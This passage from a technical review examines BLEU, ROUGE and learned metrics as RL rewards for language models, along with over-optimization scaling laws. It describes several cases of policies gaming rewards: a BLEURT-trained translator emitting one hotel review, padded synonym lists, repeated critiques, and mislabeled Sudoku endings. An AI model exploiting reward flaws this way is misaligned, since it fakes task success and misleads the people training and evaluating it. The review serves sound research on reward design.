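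The tuned Llama model lost 1.5 points overall under the BLEU reward, with the declines on benchmarks that test explicit constraints. Its accuracy fell from 76.8% to 69.2% on IFEval, which uses a program to check constraints such as a ban on commas, and from 54.2% to 49.8% on FollowBench. Its win rate on Arena-Hard, where a judge compares answers to difficult user requests, rose from 34.3% to 39.6%. BLEU does not identify which words in a prompt state a strict requirement, so an answer can violate a requirement with little loss of overlap.

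Jiang and colleagues also show how their models answered a question about whether Facebook had changed its name. The SFT model correctly answered that the company became Meta in 2021. The BLEU-trained model answered that the name had not changed, in a long paragraph that then mentioned plans for a new one. The model trained on the reward model was also wrong. One example chosen for a case study can't overturn the factuality results in *BLEUBERI*, but those results came from one model and 400 questions.

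### Other tests

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) comes closest to an outside check on *BLEUBERI*. An appendix compares the models that Chang and colleagues released with the paper's own models, which were trained with a reward model to reason before answering.

| Benchmark | BLEU-trained Qwen2.5-7B | Reward model with reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| WildBench (−100 to 100) | −6.5 | 22.2 |
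| AlpacaEval 2 | 29.5 | 54.0 |
| Arena-Hard v2 | 12.8 | 10.8 |
| Creative writing | 42.8 | 54.0 |

BLEU led only on Arena-Hard v2. The two models also differed in their training prompts and in whether they reasoned before answering, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the reward. The testing setup also matters a lot. Chang and colleagues had reported a WildBench score of 65.4 for their BLEU model on a scale from 0 to 100, which is equivalent to about +31 on the scale used here, compared with −6.5 in the table.

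Similarity rewards have had mixed results in narrower tasks. *Advancing Speech Understanding in Speech-Aware Language Models with GRPO* (2025) compared BLEU, METEOR and three versions of ROUGE as rewards for answering questions about speech. Each reward produced the best score on its own metric but usually worse scores on others, and the BLEU reward gave the best average across all the metrics. Adding the reference to the GRPO group as an extra answer improved speech translation but worsened question answering.

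In *LexReward* (2026), a ROUGE reward improved the style of a legal model's writing, but a learned reward model improved it more. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) used direct preference optimization to train a model to reconstruct a text from another model's internal representation of it. Training on pairs of outputs ranked by BERTScore hardly changed the model's BERTScore, and its outputs kept slightly less of the source's content. Training on pairs that an LLM judge ranked by content led the model to keep more of the source's content but lowered its BERTScore.

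*EAPO* (2026) uses ROUGE-L as only one of four parts of its reward for answering open-ended questions, alongside a format check, a neural relevance score and an LLM judge. All known training runs for general instruction-following with similarity rewards used models with at most 8 billion parameters.

### Why the results differ

The three main studies differ in almost every choice that could matter.

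| | Chang and colleagues | Li and colleagues | Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity reward | BLEU | ROUGE-L, BERTScore | BLEU |
| Starting models | Base, or briefly tuned | Fully tuned | Two base, one fully tuned |
| References | People and language models | Reddit, web pages, early OpenAI model | GPT-4o-mini |
| Prompts | 5,000 with lowest BLEU | 29,536 | 10,000 at random |
| Answers per prompt | 8 | 4 | 8 |
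| Longest answer in training | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0000005 |
| Main judge | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4 | GPT-4.1-mini |
| Method the paper favors | BLEU | PrefBERT | RLVRR |

The next table shows the change in average score from each method's starting model, which removes some of the differences between benchmarks. The changes from Li and colleagues are in GPT-4 ratings on the five-point scale, so only their signs and relative sizes are comparable with the rest. For the runs by Chang and colleagues, SFT means the version with 1,250 updates.

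| Study and starting model | Similarity reward | SFT | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang, Qwen 7B base | +10.3 | +11.5 | +11.6 |
| Chang, Qwen 3B base | +3.7 | +7.6 | +6.1 |
| Chang, Llama 8B after brief SFT | +3.1 | +3.0 | +2.5 |
| Jiang, Qwen 7B base | +20.0 | +24.7 | +25.7 |
| Jiang, Qwen 3B base | +14.2 | +17.1 | +19.2 |
| Jiang, Llama 8B fully tuned | −1.5 | +2.2 | +3.4 |
| Li, Qwen 3B fully tuned (ROUGE-L) | −0.22 | −1.00 | +0.40 |
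| Li, Qwen 1.5B fully tuned (ROUGE-L) | −0.59 | −0.64 | +0.58 |

#### The starting model

On base models, the studies by Chang and Jiang agree more than their conclusions suggest. On Qwen 7B, BLEU achieved 89% of the reward model's gain in *BLEUBERI* and 78% in the work by Jiang and colleagues. On Qwen 3B, the figures were 61% and 74%, so BLEU came closer to the reward model in the study by Jiang's team, which had a rival method.

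All three fully tuned models, by contrast, got worse when trained with a similarity reward. A likely reason is that base models often fail in ways that word overlap can detect, such as ignoring the request. Tuned models seldom fail in these ways, and word overlap misses most of the differences between their better and worse answers. Similarly, a BLEU reward helped translation models most when they had a lot left to learn.

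This is still a conjecture. Testing it directly would require training the base and tuned versions of one model on the same prompts, references and reward. Jiang and colleagues came closest, but they used Qwen base models and a tuned Llama model. The Italian tutoring study is a partial counterexample. Its ROUGE-L run slightly improved a model that had already been through SFT, but that run also rewarded correct answers.

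#### Prompts and length of training

Prompt selection made a difference, at least for BLEU on Qwen 7B, where choosing random prompts instead of hard ones cut the gain from 11.0 to 6.4 points. Jiang and colleagues did not select hard prompts, so they tested BLEU as a reward but not the full *BLEUBERI* method. That alone could explain the gap between the two studies on the 7B model.

The effects of prompt selection and the starting model may have the same cause. Training a base model on prompts where it already scored well did not improve it, and a tuned model may already score well on most prompts. Nobody has tried training with BLEU on the prompts that a tuned model answers worst.

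Training length is a less convincing explanation. In *BLEUBERI*, 250 updates on the 1,000 hardest prompts did as well as 1,250 updates on 5,000. Jiang and colleagues used a lower learning rate and larger batches, so their BLEU run may have stopped too early, but their run with the reward model did well under the same settings.

#### References and scorer

Poor references probably explain part of the damage that Li and colleagues found. SFT on the same references lowered the 3B model's rating from 3.90 to 2.19 on Reddit questions and from 3.75 to 3.32 on Alpaca prompts, which suggests that many of the references were worse than what the tuned models could already write. ROUGE-L also lowered the 1.5B model's rating more on Reddit questions (0.95 points) than on Alpaca prompts (0.40). But it lowered the 3B model's rating by 0.24 on both, so poor references don't explain all of the damage.

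SFT on GPT-4o-mini's answers raised the tuned Llama's average by 2.2 points, while GRPO with BLEU against such answers as the reward lowered it. The references were good enough to learn from, so the drop was caused by BLEU or by how GRPO used it.

BLEU and BERTScore did equally well in *BLEUBERI* with the same five references, so the choice between them seems to matter little. Nobody has run ROUGE-L alone under those conditions.

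#### Judges and authors

Language models produced most of the scores in all three studies, and the only human ratings came from co-authors. Language models can badly misjudge a model trained on a reward model. GPT-4 rated Li and colleagues' 3B model of this kind at 3.99, but people rated it at 2.55, largely because its answers averaged 710 words. Some of a reward model's lead over a similarity score could therefore come from language models rating long answers too highly. That can't explain the 7B result in *BLEUBERI*, where the model trained on the reward model wrote shorter answers than the BLEU-trained one.

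Each paper's conclusion also favored its own method. Li and Jiang had no reason to tune the similarity baselines carefully, while Chang and colleagues had a reason to look for conditions in which BLEU does well. There is some evidence, though, that Jiang and colleagues gave BLEU a fair chance. Jiang's and Chang's teams both tested Qwen 7B on the original Arena-Hard questions, with the same judge and opponent. Jiang's BLEU-trained model won 44.1% of its comparisons and Chang's won 29.3%, even though Jiang's starting model had scored lower (8.9% compared with 16.2%).

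## What happens when the score is pushed too far

Most of the training runs described so far give a model's quality only at the end of training, which doesn't show whether more training would have helped or hurt. *Over-optimization* means raising a proxy past the point where the quality it stands for stops improving. To find that point, researchers have to optimize for the same score to increasing degrees and ask people to judge the output at each level.

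### Picking the best of 2,048 summaries

Stiennon and colleagues used best-of-N sampling to vary how strongly they optimized for ROUGE, so they didn't have to train a new policy for each level. Their supervised model with 1.3 billion parameters wrote up to 2,048 summaries of a post, they selected the one with the highest ROUGE score against the reference, and labelers judged the selected summaries. They then repeated the test with three of their reward models in place of ROUGE. ROUGE and the reward models use different scales, but this doesn't affect the test because only the ranking of the outputs matters.

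As N grew, the summaries picked using ROUGE improved for a while and then got worse. Their quality peaked sooner and at a substantially lower level than with any of the reward models, and then fell faster.

Optimizing too hard against an earlier version of the team's own reward model also made summaries worse. The later versions still had flaws that a policy could exploit. The team added a pointless "What should I do?" to the end of reference summaries for posts from a forum for embarrassing stories. The reward model with 1.3 billion parameters scored the altered summary higher than the original about two-thirds of the time, and the one with 6.7 billion did so about a quarter of the time.

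### Why noise alone doesn't produce a peak

Under the normal model used earlier to compare agreement rates, the highest-scoring of 16 outputs is on average $1.77\,r$ standard deviations better in quality than the mean. Picking that output would therefore improve quality by 0.39 standard deviations with ROUGE on Reddit summaries ($r=0.22$) and by 1.22 with BLEU on chatbot answers ($r=0.69$).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, analyze the same situation from the score's side. If the score is quality plus independent normal noise, then

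$$\mathbb{E}[\text{quality}\mid\text{score}=s]=\text{mean quality}+r^2\,(s-\text{mean score}).$$

At $r=0.69$, about 48% of any gain in the score is a gain in quality, and at $r=0.22$ about 5% is. The rest is scoring error. The slope is positive for any positive $r$, so optimizing against a weak scorer of this kind is inefficient but never lowers quality on average. The ROUGE curve must therefore have some other cause.

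Rare, large scoring errors are one possible cause. Suppose one output in 1,000 is of average quality but gets a top score for a reason unrelated to quality. The last column of the table shows results for the better scorer with such errors added. All figures are gains in quality, measured in standard deviations.

| N | Normal model, r = 0.22 | Normal model, r = 0.69 | r = 0.69 with rare errors |
|---|---|---|---|
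| 16 | 0.39 | 1.22 | 1.20 |
| 128 | 0.57 | 1.79 | 1.57 |
| 512 | 0.67 | 2.10 | 1.26 |
| 2,048 | 0.76 | 2.37 | 0.31 |

At least one undeserving output turns up less than 2% of the time with 16 samples but 87% of the time with 2,048, and the procedure picks one whenever any turn up. Yet these errors would lower the scorer's agreement rate by only about 0.05 percentage points, far too little for a test on 889 pairs to detect. A good agreement rate is therefore a poor guide to how far a score can be pushed.

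### Heavy tails and the KL penalty

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, find that whether a KL penalty protects against errors in the reward depends on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. If the errors are light-tailed, as normally distributed errors are, loosening the penalty lets the optimal policy reach arbitrarily high quality. If they are heavy-tailed, so that huge errors are much more common, some policies get an arbitrarily high reward with no more quality than the starting model.

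A numerical example shows how the penalty fails. Suppose the starting model writes a certain text once in $10^{16}$ answers, and the text has average quality but a score of 100 million. A policy that writes it once in 10,000 answers gains 10,000 points of average score. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.003, because the other 9,999 answers haven't changed. The penalty therefore barely increases, and average quality stays the same.

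Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in actual reward models and found tails consistent with light-tailed error. BLEU, ROUGE and cosine similarity can't exceed 1, and GRPO limits the advantage of any answer in a group of eight to about 2.65. An undeserving text can still reach the top of the scale despite these limits, and the example in the table depends only on that.

### When the correlation weakens near the top

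A score can also stop tracking quality among the outputs it ranks highest. Gao and colleagues give the example of a reward model trained on answers where the longer one was always better. The model will keep favoring longer answers, even at lengths where extra text no longer helps. Word overlap can fail similarly once all the outputs are on topic, because the remaining differences are largely in wording.

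*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking relative to a *base policy*, the one in use before optimization. A proxy counts as good if it correlates with the true reward on the base policy's behavior. Reward hacking occurs when optimizing such a proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. In the paper's traffic example, the proxy is average speed and the true reward is based on commute time. The two are closely related under typical human driving, but a policy optimized for average speed does worse than human drivers on the true reward.

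An agreement rate measured on existing answers tests only the base-policy half of this definition. The news summarizer that Paulus and colleagues trained on ROUGE-L alone meets the other half, because people found its summaries less readable than the original model's. A policy's true reward can also fall from its peak and still be higher than when training began. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) covers that case by defining over-optimization as a regime in which more proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward, regardless of where the policy started.

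*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues, traces the problem to compression. A single number can't capture everything people care about, so outputs of very different quality share a score, and optimization drifts toward whichever is easiest to produce. In the drug-trial example, BLEU gave a true sentence and its contradiction the same score.

### Measured curves

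Human judgments cost too much to trace these curves finely. Gao and colleagues therefore let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for people and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices, then optimized policies against the smaller models. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the true score followed

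$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how quickly quality rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly over-optimization lowers it. Setting the derivative to zero gives a best-of-N peak at $d=\alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$, and the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. The team fitted the best-of-N formula on up to 1,000 samples and then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

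Larger reward models had a smaller $\beta$, and more training comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models hardly beat chance. Gao and colleagues attribute $\alpha$ partly to ordinary noise and $\beta$ mostly to the correlation weakening outside familiar text. Their stand-in for people was a reward model too, so the curves would not show any faults it shared with the smaller ones.

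*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model. The study used GPT-4's choices to measure quality. A quadratic in $d$ fitted about equally well, so the logarithm may not mean much. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* notes that Gao and colleagues did not find an explicit law for the amount of preference data.

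None of these methods applies directly to BLEU. Researchers can't enlarge it or train it on more comparisons, so the references are the main thing they can improve.

### Where a similarity score has its maximum

BLEU, ROUGE-L F1 and cosine similarity have one advantage over a reward model, which is that their highest-scoring output is known to be a copy of the reference. The reference is normally a good text, so if a model could fully optimize one of these scores, its output would be sensible.

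The difficulty is that the policy writes without seeing the reference. All it can do is raise its average score over the references that might plausibly exist. For embedding cosine, the effect follows from the formula. If $\mathbf{u}$ is the unit vector of the answer and $\mathbf{v}^*$ that of the unknown reference, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}^*]=\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{v}^*],$$

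which is greatest when the answer points toward the average of the possible references. Suppose a question has two equally likely references whose vectors are at right angles. An answer that matches one of them exactly has an expected cosine of 0.5. An answer halfway between them, if such a text exists, has 0.71.

Training on cosine similarity can therefore favor a noncommittal answer over a good one. This may partly explain why the models that Li and colleagues trained on BERTScore, which also averages cosines, gave generic answers. It also helps justify Pappone and colleagues' correction, which subtracts the answer's similarity to an average text.

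A metric trained on human ratings may not give the reference text the highest score. A policy trained with one such metric as its reward learned to produce a text that scored well against any reference.

### One hotel review for every sentence

In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) took translation models that had finished ordinary training and trained them further on six metrics, one at a time, using minimum risk training with 12 candidate translations per sentence. The table shows four of the English-to-German runs, each at the point where the metric used for training was highest. A fall of more than 100% means the score became negative.

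| Trained on | BLEU | BERTScore | BLEURT | COMET | Updates to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% | 100 |
| COMET | −14.8% | −3.0% | +1.7% | +13.4% | 550 |
| BLEURT | −100% | −107% | +15.0% | −435% | 5,750 |

The model trained on BLEURT had stopped translating and often produced the same clumsy German praise for a hotel's location and helpful staff, whatever the source sentence. Two versions of this text, differing by one capital letter, made up 1,075 of its 3,003 test translations. BLEURT gave the text 0.87 when the reference was "123" and 0.90 when the reference was "a".

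BLEURT does not require any word of the output to match the reference, and the policy exploited this. Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the translation training data, which made sentences of that kind easy for the policy to produce. They suspect that BLEURT does not penalize such sentences because its own training data came from similar sources.

BARTScore, which rates a text by the probability a language model assigns it, failed differently. In the German-to-English run, the policy learned to output "Mallorca!" over and over, because repetition is easy to predict. When the team used only BARTScore's recall, the policy learned endings that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score.

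BLEU appears perfectly stable in the table only because training on it changed nothing. The team had already chosen the starting model for its high BLEU, and the score never rose above that level. In the other five directions, BLEU peaked within 200 updates. These runs show that training on BLEU could do little more for those models, but they don't show that the score stays reliable under heavy optimization.

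Both repairs put word-level information back into the objective. One mixed the BLEURT objective with ordinary word prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{BLEURT}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{word prediction}}.$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.4 or 0.6, the collapse disappeared and the trained metrics still improved. The other repair added BERTScore to BLEURT, which removes the incentive to produce the hotel review because its tokens match almost nothing in most references. Adding COMET instead also worked and raised the COMET score by about 14.5%. With either combination, the test translations were as varied as the references. However, the team judged the repairs with automatic metrics, and notes that comparing metrics can't expose a fault they all share.

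### Rare patterns that training makes common

*Reward Gaming in Conditional Text Generation* (Pang, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) reports a less dramatic failure with BLEURT. As a German-to-English model trained, its translations of long sentences became more and more repetitive, even though its BLEURT score rose from 63.9 to 65.5. BLEURT gave very repetitive translations an average of 42.7 and normal ones 42.3, so it did not penalize repetition. Only 58 of the 247,157 rated translations used to train BLEURT were that repetitive, so the training data contained almost no evidence that people dislike such translations.

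Pang and colleagues also trained a model to complete Sudoku grids, a task where they could check whether each grid was valid. The reward came from a classifier trained to predict validity. In its million training examples, they mislabeled 500 invalid grids ending in 7 as valid. The classifier was still 99.3% accurate on held-out grids. After reinforcement learning, about 85% of the model's grids ended in 7 and fewer than 15% were valid, yet the average reward was above 0.8. A model trained only to imitate the grids labeled valid, including the mislabeled ones, produced valid grids 74.7% of the time.

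This resembles the table's example of rare errors, except that the policy learned to produce the rare case. The damage can also occur without mislabeled data. In another version, every training grid ended in 1, and the classifier accepted 659 of 1,000 invalid grids with other endings.

The team found the same thing in rewards that score text without a reference. One scored each word of a translation for errors, and raters had marked 98.3% of ellipses as correct. After training, more than three-quarters of the model's translations contained an ellipsis. Another used a classifier to check whether a summary was faithful to its sources. More than 90% of the resulting summaries were at most two tokens long, which left little room for false claims. The shortest summary in the classifier's training data had seven tokens.

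Unlike a learned reward, a fixed formula can't pick up errors from mislabeled examples. It can still fail to penalize undesirable outputs, and three papers from 2026 describe policies that exploited such an omission.

### Critiques that multiplied, then repeated

In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a judge model to read two answers, write a critique and pick the better answer. A judge can pick correctly for bad reasons, so the team also rewarded it when its critique resembled a human's. Another language model extracted the points in both critiques and measured how well they matched.

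Recall, the share of the human's points that the judge also made, was the most accurate version of this measure in a check on 49 examples. It classified 46 critiques correctly, one more than the best F1 version. But when recall served as the training reward, the judge learned to write a huge number of criticisms, because recall doesn't penalize those that match none of the human's points. Its reward rose while its benchmark results fell.

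The team switched to F1, which combines recall with precision. Late in training, the judge began to repeat identical criticisms, wrote very long responses, and picked the better answer less often. Repetition can raise F1 if the scorer counts each copy. Suppose the human made two points, and the judge makes one of them along with three irrelevant ones. Its recall is 1/2, its precision is 1/4 and its F1 is 0.33. If it states the matching point six times, precision rises to 6/9 and F1 to 0.57. The reward was 1 for any F1 above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so repetition alone would raise the reward from 0 to 1.

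Since 2002, BLEU's clipping rule has kept repeated words from inflating a text's score. Wang and colleagues similarly instructed their scoring model to check for repeated arguments before making any comparison. Their account of the problem gives no figures from before and after they added this instruction.

### Synonyms that cost nothing

*AffectGPT-RL* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to name the emotions of people in videos. The reward is an F1 score between the model's list of emotion words and the reference list. Before comparing the lists, the scorer merges word forms and synonyms, then sorts emotions into broader groups, so "joyful" can match "happy".

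Synonyms are also merged when precision is calculated, so five synonyms count as one item and the extra words don't lower it. The model began to write long lists of overlapping words, each of which gave it another chance to match the reference. Even a word from a new group raises F1 if its chance of matching is more than half the current score, which is the same condition under which padding raises ROUGE-L.

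Lian and colleagues multiplied the reward by a length penalty whenever the model's list had more words ($n$) than the reference list ($m$). They tried three formulas. The table shows the multiplier each one gives for a three-word reference, followed by the paper's test scores.

| Penalty | 6 words | 12 words | Test score | Overlong lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 68.39 | Yes |
| $\log m/\log n$ | 0.61 | 0.44 | 68.05 | No |
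| $m/n$ | 0.50 | 0.25 | 67.79 | No |
| $1/(n-m+1)$ | 0.25 | 0.10 | 67.60 | No |

All three formulas stopped the long lists, but the harshest interfered with the reward during training, so the team recommends the other two. The logarithmic formula has a flaw when the reference is a single word, because $\log m$ is then 0 and any longer list earns nothing unless the code handles that case separately.

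The test score in the table comes from the same metric as the reward, and the model with the long lists scores highest of the four. Anyone who looked only at that score would have kept this model. The team noticed the problem by reading its answers.

### Agents that match the same step twice

In the third case, the reference is one of the policy's own attempts. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes training models on multi-step simulated household tasks. When one attempt in a group succeeds, the method compares each step of the failed attempts with the steps of the successful one. A step from a failed attempt gets partial credit if a frozen network scores it as similar enough.

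Household tasks involve many routine actions, such as walking to a shelf and looking at it. An agent that wandered back and forth could match the same reference step repeatedly, and a plain sum of matches would reward it each time. Xu and colleagues therefore credit each reference step at most once, and only if it comes later in the reference than every step already credited. They also leave the attempt's overall success or failure out of this calculation, so that credit for similar steps can't turn a failure into a success.

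Removing the rule lowered the success rate from 93.7% to 90.1% for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. Each version was run three times, and one version had a standard deviation of 4.1 points, so the difference is only about 1.4 standard errors. The drop was larger on tasks that involve examining an object, from 88.6% to 66.5%. Even without the rule, the agents did better than the 86.7% reported for the method that Xu and colleagues built on, so the results are evidence of only a modest flaw in the reward.

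### Restraints that work for any score

These repairs came after someone had seen the failure, and fixing one failure can expose another, as the change from recall to F1 did. Pang and colleagues doubted that banning particular words would help for long. In separate runs, their translation model overused "conduct" or "in accordance with" instead of ellipses.

More general restraints limit the policy instead of correcting the score. The most common is the KL penalty, but Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping early. At any given distance from the starting model, true quality was the same with or without the penalty, though they warn that this result may depend on their settings. Deciding when to stop requires a measure of quality independent of the score being optimized, and Pang and colleagues make the same point about choosing the strength of the penalty. In their BLEURT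 runs, repetition remained a problem even under a strong penalty.

Mixing word prediction into training, as Yan and colleagues did, has a longer record with similarity rewards. It also fixed the ROUGE-trained news summarizer, but it pulls the policy toward the references, including their faults. This is less of a drawback with a similarity reward than with a reward model, because the similarity score already pulls the policy toward the references.

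With a reward model, developers can also collect new human comparisons of the policy's latest outputs and retrain the reward model on them. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance $d$ into $k$ such rounds adds $\beta d\log k$ to the final quality. BLEU can't be retrained, so its users can respond to new human judgments only by stopping or by changing the formula.

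### Why BLEUBERI saw little of this

The models that Chang and colleagues trained with BLEU improved on benchmarks and showed no sign of collapse. BLEU itself probably explains part of this. A fixed text like the hotel review can't score well on every prompt, because BLEU rewards matching the reference's word sequences, which change with each prompt. Clipping keeps repetition from raising the score, and the brevity penalty lowers the score of two-word answers. The team also cut answers off at 512 tokens, which limits padding.

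The starting point also helped, since word overlap seems to track quality best when a model's outputs are much worse than the references. In Li and colleagues' runs on fully tuned models, the reward or the amount of repetition rose but people's ratings did not improve, which looks more like mild over-optimization.

The remaining explanation is that the training lasted only 1,250 updates. In the BLEURT experiment, BLEURT was still rising after more than 5,000 updates, and early in the run COMET improved too. If Yan and colleagues had stopped at that early stage, BLEURT would have looked like a good reward. Update counts don't compare well between models of different sizes, so this is only a rough guide, but the experiment shows that a brief success can come before a collapse.

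In *BLEUBERI*, a shorter run on the 1,000 hardest prompts did as well as the full run, which is weak evidence that quality levels off with more training. The policy could have already learned what it could from BLEU, or quality may have been near a peak and would have fallen with further training. The full run also used easier prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training longer.

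One pass over 5,000 prompts is therefore a weak test of over-optimization. It supports using BLEU for about the same amount of training, on models that start about as far below their references. A harder test would train for many passes, save the model at intervals, and have people compare each version with the previous one. It would also need to measure BLEU on new prompts, since a model that sees the same references repeatedly can raise its score by memorizing them.

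Such a test should also include larger policies. Gao and colleagues found that a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimized no more than one with 1.2 billion, but they tried only those two sizes. Pang and colleagues cite experiments outside language, including traffic control and video games, in which more capable agents exploited a flawed reward more effectively and did worse on the true objective.

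## Rewards that keep the reference but compare differently

BLEU, ROUGE and embedding cosine compare an output with the whole reference answer, although only some parts of the reference determine whether an answer is good. Several newer methods use the same kind of reference but compare it with the output differently. Some clearly beat BLEU while using few extra resources. All of them still depend on human judgment, which may enter through ratings, references or the data used to train the model that writes or checks the references.

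### PrefBERT: a small network that rates answers

Li and colleagues built PrefBERT as a reward for GRPO. It has 150 million parameters and reads the reference and the output together as one string, whereas BERTScore encodes them separately. The team trained it on 19,000 examples, each with a reference, an output and a quality rating $s$ from 1 to 5. They rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and trained the network's prediction $\hat r$ to minimize the squared error:

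$$r_i=\frac{s_i-1}{4},\qquad \text{loss}=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat r_i-r_i)^2.$$

A rating of 4 becomes 0.75, so a prediction of 0.60 adds an error of 0.0225. During GRPO, $\hat r$ is the reward.

As with BLEURT and COMET, human judgment enters through the ratings as well as the references. The ratings came from two datasets: Prometheus-preference, which consists mainly of long answers, and MOCHA, which covers the correctness of shorter ones. Li and colleagues describe the ratings as human but don't say who gave them, so language models may have supplied some.

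PrefBERT does not read the prompt, so it can favor answers that follow an instruction such as "explain in two sentences" only if the reference follows it too. PrefBERT can also lower its training loss by predicting which prompts tend to get good answers, which doesn't help GRPO compare answers to the same prompt.

The table gives results for policies that started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with a much larger Qwen model for comparison. Ratings run from 1 to 5. The last rating column weights the three sources of test prompts equally.

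| Training | GPT-4 | People, as reported | People, equal weights | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 3.27 | 194 |
| PrefBERT reward | 3.98 | 3.36 | 3.55 | 258 |
| Reward model, 3 billion parameters | 3.99 | 2.55 | 2.52 | 710 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, no extra training | 4.13 | 3.61 | 3.72 | 220 |

People rated the long answers from the policy trained with the reward model much less favorably than GPT-4 did. The reward model gave longer answers such high scores that the policy's answers reached the 1,024-token limit by step 60, and their length added ten hours to the training run.

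PrefBERT's overall human rating of 3.36 is inconsistent with its ratings on the three sources, which are 3.50, 3.55 and 3.60, because a weighted average can't be lower than all three. If the source ratings are correct, PrefBERT beat the starting model by 0.28 points and the ROUGE-L policy by 0.35. If the overall rating is correct, those leads shrink to 0.15 and 0.05, and with 150 prompts the 0.05 lead could easily be due to chance.

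The raters were all co-authors. They weren't shown the models' names, but the PrefBERT policy's answers were easy to recognize. About 81% of them used formatting such as headings and lists, compared with 29% of the starting model's answers. Several of the PrefBERT policy's answers printed in the paper also begin with "Certainly!"

One example in the paper suggests that presentation influenced the authors' assessments. When asked who Jagadeesh Kanna is, the PrefBERT policy described the founder of an online furniture company, whereas the reference and the starting model both described a film actor. The paper cites the policy's answer as an example of better instruction-following and praises its depth.

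### RLVRR: keywords in order, plus style checks

Jiang and colleagues reduce each reference to its key terms. Before training, GPT-4o-mini lists the points that an answer to the prompt should cover. For each point, it picks one- or two-word keywords from the reference. The keywords make up about 15% of the reference's text. During training, a program finds them in the output by pattern matching and keeps their order and any repeats.

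For key point $m$, let $K_m$ be the sequence of keywords found in the output and $K^*_m$ the sequence in the reference. The content reward uses the longest common subsequence, as ROUGE-L does, but only on the keywords:

$$R_{\text{content}}=\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\text{LCS}(K_m,K^*_m)}{\max(|K_m|,|K^*_m|)}.$$

The team used three references per prompt and counted the best match for each key point.

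GPT-4o-mini also writes three to six small Python programs for each prompt to check measurable features of the reference's style, such as length, paragraph count and use of headings. Each check has a weight, and the style reward is the total weight of the checks the output passes. The final reward is the average of the content and style rewards.

Suppose the reference is "the drug reduced deaths in the trial but caused severe headaches". The first key point, the benefit, has the keywords "drug", "reduced" and "deaths". The second, the harm, has one keyword, "severe headaches". The last column shows a simpler score, the share of the four keywords that occur anywhere in the output.

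| Output | Content reward | Keywords present |
|---|---|---|
| "the drug reduced deaths but caused severe headaches" | 1.00 | 100% |
| "the drug increased deaths and caused severe headaches" | 0.83 | 75% |
| "deaths were reduced by the drug, which caused severe headaches" | 0.67 | 100% |
| "fewer patients died, but many had bad headaches" | 0 | 0% |
| "drug reduced deaths severe headaches" | 1.00 | 100% |
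| The same five words written twice | 0.50 | 100% |

The formula leaves out the connecting words that inflate BLEU and ROUGE, but it still scores the false sentence above two true ones because it gives no credit for synonyms and penalizes changes in word order.

#### Can a policy just insert keywords?

A bare list of the keywords in the right order gets the maximum content reward. The policy isn't given the keywords, but it can output likely terms, and wrong ones don't lower the content reward.

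Jiang and colleagues tested a cruder reward, the share of keywords present in the answer. On the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, it lowered the average over five benchmarks from 31.1 to 17.8, slightly below the 18.1 reached with no content reward. The model had learned to write very long answers that contained more keywords. Scoring keyword order and dividing by the length of the longer sequence discourage this, because repeated or misplaced keywords lower the score.

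They report no test of whether the model inserted keywords in the right order, and the evidence that it didn't is indirect. Answers grew longer early in training, then became shorter and stabilized. An LLM judge rated them well, but no people rated them. The style checks may also have discouraged bare lists.

#### Results and cost

Jiang and colleagues compared several rewards on the same 10,000 prompts. The table gives the average over the five benchmarks for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. The added training time is measured against a random reward on the 3-billion-parameter model. RLPR and rubrics are explained below.

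| Training | Average | Added training time |
|---|---|---|
| RLVRR | 39.8 | 0.71% |
| Reward model, 8 billion parameters | 37.3 | 8.28% |
| Rubrics, checked by GPT-4o-mini | 37.2 | 6.05% |
| RLPR | 36.7 | 6.43% |
| SFT | 36.3 | – |
| BLEU | 31.6 | 0.67% |

Preparing the extra references, keywords and style checks cost $21.36. RLVRR also beat SFT on ten times as many examples, which averaged 38.5.

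Most of RLVRR's 2.5-point lead over the reward model comes from two benchmarks that test whether responses follow explicit constraints, where it led by 4.6 and 5.6 points. It led by at most 1.4 points on the three that use a judge's preferences to measure general quality.

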